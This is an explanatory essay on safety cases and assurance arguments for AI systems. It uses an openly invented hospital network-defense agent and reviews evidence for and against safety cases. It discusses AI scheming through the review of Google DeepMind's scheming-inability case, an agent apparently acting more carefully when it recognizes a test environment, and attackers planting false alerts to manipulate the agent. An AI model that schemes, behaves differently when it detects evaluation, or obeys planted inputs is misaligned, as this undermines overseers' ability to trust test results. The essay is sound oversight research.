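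A rule that accepted the records whenever an activity log was present overclaimed in 75% of cases, as did a rule that checked only for the right format. A rule that checked for a ledger of events overclaimed in 50%. Solozobov's own method, which checks each property separately, never overclaimed, but its average accuracy was only 56%. A method can easily avoid overclaims by returning "not enough evidence" too often, so its accuracy matters as much as its overclaim rate.

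Solozobov invented the cases and derived the correct answers from how they were built. The 75% therefore depends on how many cases had insufficient records, and it doesn't estimate how often companies or evaluators overclaim. Overclaiming is easy to see at the accounting firm. A log may show that the invoice agent opened last month's reconciliation at 10:14. Unless the log also records what the agent took from the file and whether anyone had permitted it to look there, the firm can't tell a harmless check from a copied answer.

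## What does a complete argument look like for one system?

An assurance argument for an AI agent that defends a hospital's network needs most of these methods at once. The hospital, the agent and all the test results in this example are invented. When attackers break into the network, the agent reads the security alerts, works out which machines are compromised, and isolates them by blocking their traffic or switching off their network ports. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a similar research system, in which language models infer how far an attack has gone and a digital twin checks the recovery commands.

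Isolating the wrong machine can be dangerous. If a ventilator in this hospital loses its connection, it keeps pumping air but its alarms no longer reach the nurses' station. The hospital's main claim is therefore that the agent wrongly isolates a life-support machine in fewer than 1% of incidents. The hospital has 140 such machines, including ventilators and dialysis machines. An isolation is wrong if it disconnects a life-support machine that wasn't compromised, whether the agent isolates the machine itself or something else, such as a ward's gateway.

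An agent that did nothing would satisfy this claim, and doing nothing is sometimes better than defending. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. When the attacker went straight for the payroll server, doing nothing led to less overall harm than using any of the automated defenders, because they disrupted so much ordinary work. The hospital therefore adds a second claim, that the agent isolates the first compromised machine within ten minutes in at least 70% of incidents.

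### Thirty scenarios or 300 runs?

The hospital has three buildings with different network layouts. In the main building, office computers and clinical machines share one network. In the maternity building, each ward has its own zone behind a firewall. In the heart center, all the life-support machines are in one zone behind a single gateway.

For each building, an outside security firm randomly chose ten incidents from a catalogue of 600 incidents at similar hospitals and rebuilt them in the digital twin. It ran each of the 30 scenarios ten times. In 300 runs, the agent never wrongly isolated a life-support machine.

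Before the test, the hospital set two limits on the failure rate. It must be below 1% for the agent to work alone, and below 10% for a three-month trial in which an engineer on duty can reverse any isolation.

| Assumption about runs of the same scenario | Independent trials | Upper bound | 1% claim | 10% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 300 | 0.99% | Supported | Supported |
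| They always agree | 30 | 9.5% | Unresolved | Supported |

A correlation of only 0.001 between runs of the same scenario would push the upper bound above 1%, and this test can't rule out a correlation that small. The hospital therefore counts 30 trials, which supports the 10% claim but leaves the 1% claim unresolved.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain what the repeated runs contribute. They split the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts:

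variance of the average = (variance between scenarios + average variance within a scenario) / number of scenarios

More runs of each scenario reduce only the second part. Suppose the agent isolates a ventilator in every incident of one kind, which makes up 5% of all incidents, and never does so otherwise. Thirty randomly chosen scenarios have a 21% chance of including none of that kind, whether the firm runs each scenario ten times or a thousand.

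The 300 runs do support the narrower claim that the agent's average failure rate on these 30 scenarios is below 1%, as long as each run starts afresh. But the hospital needs to know the failure rate on future incidents, which will differ from these 30.

The 10% claim also applies only to the three buildings together. Each building had ten scenarios, so the upper bound for any one building is 26%. Even 10% would be far too high for an agent working alone, because with 40 incidents a year it would mean four wrong isolations.

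For the second claim, the firm counted a scenario as a success only if the agent isolated the first compromised machine in time in all ten runs. The agent succeeded in 26 of the 30 scenarios, which gives a lower bound of 72% and supports the claim of at least 70%.

### The claim in full

The hospital's record states the supported claim about wrong isolations as follows:

*Version 2.3 of the agent (one fixed model release, with the prompt, tools, permissions and reasoning settings listed in the record) wrongly isolates a life-support machine in fewer than 10% of incidents across the main building, maternity building and heart center, weighted equally. The claim covers single incidents of the kinds in the catalogue, with each network laid out as it was on 1 December 2026. The evidence is 30 randomly drawn scenarios, ten per building, with no failures and a 95% upper bound of 9.5%. An outside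 firm chose and scored the scenarios for a fixed fee from the hospital, and the agent's developer never saw them. The claim is valid from 1 January to 31 March 2027, or until the agent or a network layout changes.*

The next entry prevents anyone from quoting the 300 runs in support of the stricter limit:

*The claim that this rate is below 1% is unresolved. It would need 299 different scenarios without a failure, and the hospital has 30.*

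There are precedents for recording both what evidence supports and what it does not. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) mentions records of changes to public registries, where each record lists the claims it does and does not support. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives every claim a "limitation" stating what the claim does not establish and a "threat scope" stating the threat it addresses.

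*Record Sufficiency* also cites a finding that a record written only by the audited party can't establish that nothing is missing. If the agent kept the only log, it could leave out a wrong isolation without anyone knowing. The twin's network switches therefore record each isolation, and the security firm keeps the logs.

### Does the twin match the hospital?

The hospital's fidelity argument covers three things that affect which machines the agent isolates:

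| What has to match | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines can reach each other | The twin loads the hospital's switch settings every night. Engineers tried 500 random connections in both, and the results always agreed | Borrowed machines that nobody has registered |
| False alerts from ordinary work | Simulated staff send email, open files and log in remotely. Over two weeks, the twin produced 9% fewer false alerts than the hospital | Nobody compared nights or weekends |
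| Network traffic from life-support machines | The twin replays recordings from every model in use | No recordings of software updates |

The 500 matching connections give an upper bound of 0.6% on the share that differ. The false alerts matter more because they can lead the agent to isolate healthy machines. When Nyberg and colleagues added simulated staff to their network, the average chance of a false alert for each type of attack activity rose from 1.7% to 3.3% per time step. Against the attacker that headed for the payroll server, a simple rule-based defender's penalty score, which combined damage from the attack with disruption from the defense, roughly doubled. A twin of the hospital without staff would have made the agent look safer than it is, and the 9% shortfall may still do so slightly.

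Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues (2026), in *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis*, built a replica of a hospital with patient records, medical imaging, heating controls and emulated insulin pumps. They state that it lacks manufacturers' firmware, realistic hardware timing and a live link to a hospital. They reasonably consider it detailed enough to study how attacks spread and to test firewalls. It would be weaker evidence about ventilators being wrongly isolated, because a real ventilator may produce unusual traffic that its emulated version never does.

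Their evidence about false alarms is also thin. They recorded five minutes of idle traffic and found no machine that looked suspicious, but they had tuned the scoring to keep harmless traffic below the threshold. They warn that isolating equipment can interrupt care, yet the reward for their trial defense agent depends only on whether two machines are under attack, so it would not discourage an agent from blocking too much.

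### Open doubts and exclusions

The hospital also records doubts about its evidence:

| Doubt | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring misses ventilators cut off through a gateway | Answered | The firm cut off ventilators this way 50 times, and the script caught every case |
| The twin has too few false alerts | Accepted until 31 March | An engineer can reverse any isolation during the trial |
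| The agent is more careful because it recognizes the twin | Accepted until 31 March | It mentioned a test in 11 of 300 runs, and nobody has measured the effect |
| The catalogue leaves out incidents that hospitals never reported | Open for the 1% claim; accepted for the trial | Nobody knows how unreported incidents differ |

The third doubt could undercut the 10% claim as well as the 1% claim. The hospital can treat the 10% claim as supported only because its head of security has accepted this doubt, in writing, for a supervised trial. Some evidence supports relying on supervision. In Nyberg and colleagues' test, five people experienced in reading security logs handled false alerts better than any of the automated defenders. But five people are a small sample, and an engineer who is asleep when an alert arrives at 3 a.m. may not do as well.

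The claim also has four exclusions:

| Condition | Why it could matter | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who plant false alerts | They could trick the agent into isolating ventilators | Attacks by a skilled team that knows how the agent works |
| Software updates on life-support machines | The agent could mistake unusual traffic for an infection | Tests with real machines connected to the twin |
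| Two incidents at once | The agent could confuse their alerts | Scenarios that overlap |
| Injuries to patients | The claim counts lost connections, and a nurse may notice one before it does harm | A separate study of what happens on the wards |

The first exclusion is the most serious, because the agent gives attackers a way to reach ventilators that they didn't have before.

### Three changes

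*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, divides the response to a change into two phases. In the "damage" phase, engineers find the evidence or background conditions that the change calls into question, then trace every claim that depends on them. In the "recovery" phase, they repair the argument. A repair can damage another part of the argument, so they may have to repeat both phases.

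The table shows the damage from three separate changes, before anyone runs new tests:

| Claim | Before | Model update | Fourth building | Rule that blocks isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong isolations below 1% | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Wrong isolations below 10% | Supported | Unresolved | Supported for the first three buildings only | Unresolved |
| First compromised machine isolated in at least 70% of incidents | Supported | Unresolved | Supported for the first three buildings only | Unresolved |
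| The twin matches the network | Supported | Supported | Supported for the first three buildings only | Supported once the twin includes the rule |

### A model update

Both claims about the agent's behavior depend on the model, so a major update to it invalidates their evidence. The evidence about connections and false alerts still holds because the hospital's network hasn't changed. The doubt about whether the agent recognizes the twin needs a new decision, since the new model may be better at noticing it.

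To restore the 10% claim, the hospital needs 30 new scenarios without a failure. Running each one once would give the same 9.5% bound as before, with a tenth of the runs. Repeats are still useful for finding faults that appear only some of the time.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work on assessing a system that replaces an older one in the same setting. The hospital could count the old model's clean record as evidence for the new one only if it had good reason to believe that the new model is no worse. A developer's announcement that the new model is smarter is not a good reason to believe this.

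### A fourth network layout

In February the hospital opens a cancer center with a larger network and more wireless equipment. The existing claim names three buildings, so it remains valid for them but doesn't cover the fourth. If somebody switches the agent on there, the 10% figure may no longer hold for the hospital as a whole. If a quarter of incidents happen in the new building and the agent fails in all of them, the overall failure rate could be as high as 32%.

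Research on other defense agents gives mixed evidence on how worried the hospital should be. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, warn that many agents trained on fixed networks overfit to particular topologies. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise describes conventionally trained agents as "overly sensitive to minor changes in the network topology". But *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports that copies of a single agent defended network segments of different shapes and sizes better than the standard agents used for comparison.

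Nyberg and colleagues also found that removing up to three machines made no significant difference to their defenders. The change was mild, though, and one of their two attackers was never directed at those machines. The agents in all these studies were trained specifically to defend networks, so the results are weak evidence about an agent built on a general language model, and the hospital has to test its own agent.

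It first needs to add the cancer center to the twin and repeat the fidelity checks. The new scenarios should model the building's network at full size, because *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) found that larger networks contain more critical machines and are harder to defend. They should also include several kinds of attacker, since the attacker's strategy affected Nyberg and colleagues' results more than any other condition they varied.

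If the firm runs ten new scenarios in the cancer center and finds no failures, it will have 40 clean scenarios in total. With each building weighted equally, the upper bound on the overall failure rate falls from 9.5% to 7.2%, but the bound for the cancer center alone is 26%. To claim a failure rate below 10% there, the hospital needs 29 clean scenarios in that building.

### A rule outside the model

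The third change is a rule on the server that carries out the agent's commands. It rejects any command to isolate a machine on a protected list, whatever the model outputs. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes a commercial security product with a similar feature, which lets administrators exempt particular devices or network addresses from automatic containment.

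This rule is much easier to test than the agent. There are 140 life-support machines and two ways to isolate each, so engineers can send all 280 commands and check that the server rejects every one. For the machines on the list, they don't need to take a sample or calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. They should repeat the test while the server is restarting and while the list is unavailable, because the rule also has to work during an attack, when conditions may not be normal. The results would still apply after a model update because the server enforces the rule.

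To support the 10% claim again, the firm has to rerun only four of the 30 scenarios with the rule in place. In the 300 runs, the agent tried to isolate a life-support machine only in these four scenarios, and in all four the machine really was compromised. The rule would never have applied in the other 26, so those results still stand. In the four affected scenarios, the agent would now receive a rejection and might isolate the ward's gateway instead, cutting off every ventilator behind it. If the reruns produce no failures, the 9.5% bound is valid again.

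The second claim is harder to support. The agent can no longer isolate the first compromised machine in those four scenarios, so its successes fall from 26 to 22 out of 30. The lower bound on its success rate drops to 57%, which leaves the claim of at least 70% unresolved. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they can make protection against serious attacks less effective. The hospital could have an engineer decide whether to isolate listed machines, but it would then have to measure how quickly the engineer responds.

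The rule doesn't settle the 1% claim either, because life-support machines may be missing from the list. MITRE's *Medical Device Cybersecurity Regional Incident Preparedness and Response Playbook* (2018) acknowledges that many hospitals can't catalogue all their medical devices in the detail it recommends. A list that identifies machines only by network address could also miss a ventilator that comes back from repair with a new address. Staff can check every machine on the wards against the list, but the list may be out of date as soon as another hospital lends them a ventilator. A better safeguard is to keep any life-support machine off the network until it is on the list.

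The protected list also needs to include the gateways that life-support machines depend on. MITRE suggests recording which other devices each medical device depends on, and the twin can help to find them. If the network has 900 other machines, engineers can disconnect each one in turn in the twin and check whether a life-support machine loses its connection. They add any machine that causes this to the protected list. Some connections may fail only when two machines are down, so the engineers would also need to test up to 404,550 pairs. This could be automated, because the test doesn't involve the language model. If the server also stops the agent from isolating more than two machines without approval, the engineers don't have to test larger combinations.

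With all of this in place, the hospital could support the 1% claim without running 299 scenarios. The argument would depend on the list, the server and the network map, which engineers can check directly, and no longer on the agent's judgment. But protecting the gateways as well would leave the agent with fewer ways to stop an attack. Srivastava would still classify the system as high-consequence, because that classification depends on the harm a system could do without its controls.

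## Do written assurance arguments lead to better decisions?

The hospital found by working through its argument that isolating one gateway could cut off every ventilator behind it. But the hospital is invented, so the example can't show that real organizations make safer decisions when they write such arguments. Engineers have written safety cases for more than 60 years and still disagree about how much good the cases do.

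### The case for writing the argument down

Supporters mainly expect a written argument to expose gaps. A developer might plan to release any model that scores below some danger threshold without explaining why models below it are safe. Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to include that explanation so that outsiders can challenge it. A written argument also lets engineers trace which claims a change affects, as the hospital did, which is hard with a folder of test reports.

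The main alternative for regulators is to set specific rules. A British committee in the 1970s found that workplace safety rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Many rules were also out of date when they took effect or soon afterwards. AI changes faster than most workplaces, so Buhl and colleagues consider flexibility a major advantage of safety cases. With a safety case, a developer can use a test invented after the law was written.

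Buhl and colleagues also list disadvantages of safety cases. Rules are easier to enforce consistently, and the public can see what they require. Judging a safety case takes expertise that a regulator may lack, so a weak case could get through. A regulator that depends on companies to explain their own systems may also come to favor them. Buhl and colleagues still conclude that safety cases are worthwhile for the highest-risk systems.

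### What developers have published since

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed at least two of those reports.

Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Six outsiders spent about four person-months reviewing the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise its clarity but criticize both claims.

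The first step assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The reviewers offer two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, which sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. However, the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties, so only the CrowdStrike accident meets their definition.

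On the second step, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks these abilities in use. They also found that the case leaves important terms undefined, so it is unclear what counts as severe harm, whether the tested system includes tools and memory, and whether "internal deployment" covers one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

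The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious flaws in a developer's published argument. It doesn't show that the argument improved a decision, because the reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. They also judged the argument by Assurance 2.0, a demanding method that Bloomfield helped to develop, and some of their objections are about the argument's form.

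### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and everyone on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an official inquiry, which published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

Haddon-Cave found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 but missed the key dangers, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave calling the document "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise".

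MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the safety case as the best opportunity to catch the aircraft's design flaws. It concludes that if the writers had taken proper care, they would have identified the fire risks from a duct and from an in-flight refueling modification, and the ministry would not have lost the aircraft.

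The accident is therefore stronger evidence against careless safety cases than against safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave recommended a new approach to them, and in his 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review* he welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of the 84 recommendations, including that one. Still, the Nimrod safety case shows how much effort people can put into an argument without learning that their system is dangerous.

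### Leveson's objection and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks carelessness is only part of the problem. She has criticized the safety case approach itself in papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). A central objection is that writing to prove a system safe invites confirmation bias, because the writers look for evidence that supports that conclusion. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

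Leveson's alternative is a required process. In a 2014 post to the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, Leveson argued that engineers who must follow set steps can't choose what to show the regulator or leave out bad news. In the same thread, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civilian aircraft don't suffer badly from it. Set steps make it harder to omit evidence, but somebody still has to interpret the results. New AI agents also lack the long safety record that supports the checklist for aircraft software.

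Supporters of safety cases have three main replies. One is to have someone else argue the opposite. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case followed Leveson's suggestion and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each wrote down concerns separately before the group discussed them and developed three arguments against the case. One was that people can't reliably oversee an AI system that produces more work than they can read.

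Independent review can fail too. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's procurement organization, counts the creation of an independent Military Aviation Authority among the Review's most significant results. But even a fully independent reviewer may lack time. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that reviewers who have to extract an argument from hundreds of pages may comment mainly on its presentation.

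Another reply is to record doubts about the argument, called defeaters, so that the writers can't quietly drop them. Few published cases do so. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial cases with no mention of defeaters. The search yielded only six usable safety arguments, including the research team's own. Companies may record more doubts in confidential cases, but outsiders can't check.

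The remaining reply is to keep the argument up to date, since people learn nothing from a document they never revisit. This is especially important for arguments that a model lacks some ability. Google DeepMind's case depends partly on the model having limited situational awareness, but developers have reason to improve situational awareness because it makes products more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behavior would make it invalid.

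### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

A single figure for confidence in an argument would help managers compare systems, but it can also mislead them. Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, examined 12 methods for calculating such a figure and found implausible results for nine. The other three lacked an example from which the researchers could build a fair test.

In one example, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated every hazard on a list. If they have almost no confidence that the list is complete, they should have little confidence in the conclusion. The method that Graydon and Holloway tested barely reacts:

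| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, method tested | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby's method |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

Another method's score depended on how engineers divided up the hazards. The evidence was weak for one of the 21 hazards, but the argument still scored 0.765 out of 1 for safety. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 well-supported hazards into one, the score fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

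The last column of the table comes from the reply by Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Their method multiplies the 90% confidence that the engineers have dealt with the listed hazards by the confidence that the list is complete. In practice they would reject the argument in the last row before calculating anything, because it would fail their logical review.

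They also no longer recommend, for general use, the two calculations that gave the accounting firm 81% and 80%. In a large argument, these always produce a low figure. For example, if 50 independent claims each have 95% confidence, multiplying gives 8%. The new method takes into account how the claims relate. If testing and code analysis check for the same faults, the second should raise confidence instead of lowering it.

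The new method's result can still depend on how people divide an argument. If two parts have 95% and 50% confidence, their average is 72.5%. If engineers split the first part into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because assessors should have less confidence in each smaller piece of evidence. Their objection is reasonable, but it relies on assessors to lower the figures.

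A method that passes these tests could still give wrong figures. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with low figures have more accidents.

### How strong is the evidence?

The same lack of testing affects safety cases as a whole. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for their value "poor", even though all three have helped develop them. The main study of their effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Habli and colleagues regard accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The fall in offshore accidents after the Piper Alpha disaster is more impressive, but much else in the industry changed at the same time.

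There is hardly more evidence for the methods of calculating confidence, as only two of the 12 had any empirical assessment. In one experiment, 31 students judged parts of an argument, and their answers differed from the method's about as much as from their own earlier answers. That is encouraging, but the researchers used the students' answers both to set up the method and to test it. In a survey about the other method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but the survey did not test whether it would.

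Better studies are hard to run because no company will build the same aircraft twice to compare two ways of assuring it, and most safety cases are confidential. Habli and colleagues point out that the evidence for most other safety activities is no better, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, such as spending the same money on more tests.

They recommend studying how safety cases affect people's behavior, which is more practical than waiting for accidents. Researchers could hide ten known flaws in an AI agent's test results, then give the results to two groups, only one of which also gets a written argument. If the group with the argument found more flaws, that would support the main claim in favor of safety cases. If it found fewer, Leveson's concern would look more serious.

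### What do AI safety cases lack?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but left out much of the practice. In aerospace, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout that process, not because a test aircraft flew without crashing. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and rely on its test results.

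Feakins and colleagues want developers to explain earlier choices too, such as how they changed training to limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons. They also question the focus on catastrophes, asking whether a wrongly learned goal is a hazard only when the damage could reach billions of dollars.

Some AI safety researchers reject safety cases altogether. Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so the criticism applies mainly to how AI researchers use them. This reply doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, because engineers who spend years arguing that their system is safe may still become attached to that conclusion.

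The larger weakness in their position is the evidence that safety cases work in other industries, which a paper co-written by Habli had already called poor. They say that borrowing safety cases makes sense only if methods from those industries carry over to AI, but the methods also have to work in the industries they come from.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) addresses the problem that a good safety case no longer shows that its writers understood the system. An AI model can now produce a coherent document that nobody involved understands, and managers under pressure to release a product may not examine it closely.

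They propose that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding of the decision, the way they have framed it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. The decision-maker has to be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. The hospital's head of security, for example, might have to predict which claims would lose support after a model update. The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters.

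This could have helped with the Nimrod, since "it has flown for 30 years" doesn't explain why a hot duct can't start a fire. But a manager could rehearse the answers, and the statement could become another paper exercise. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working near people. They devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet.

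### What the law requires

In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms need a regulator to approve their safety case. The main American and European laws on advanced AI require no comparable approval. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

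| Law | Start | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
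| EU, AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; developers that sign the voluntary code also justify accepting the risks that remain |

A safety framework is a company's general plan for managing the risks of its models, so publishing one is not an argument that a particular model is safe. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case can build on a framework, but the developer must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Independent audits may not supply this explanation, because a company that follows a weak framework will still pass an audit that checks only whether the framework was followed.

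The EU's code comes closest to requiring an assurance argument. Developers that sign it send regulators a report on each model that explains why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. But a developer can decline to sign and show in another way that it complies with the Act. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so outside experts may not get to review them as they reviewed Google DeepMind's case.
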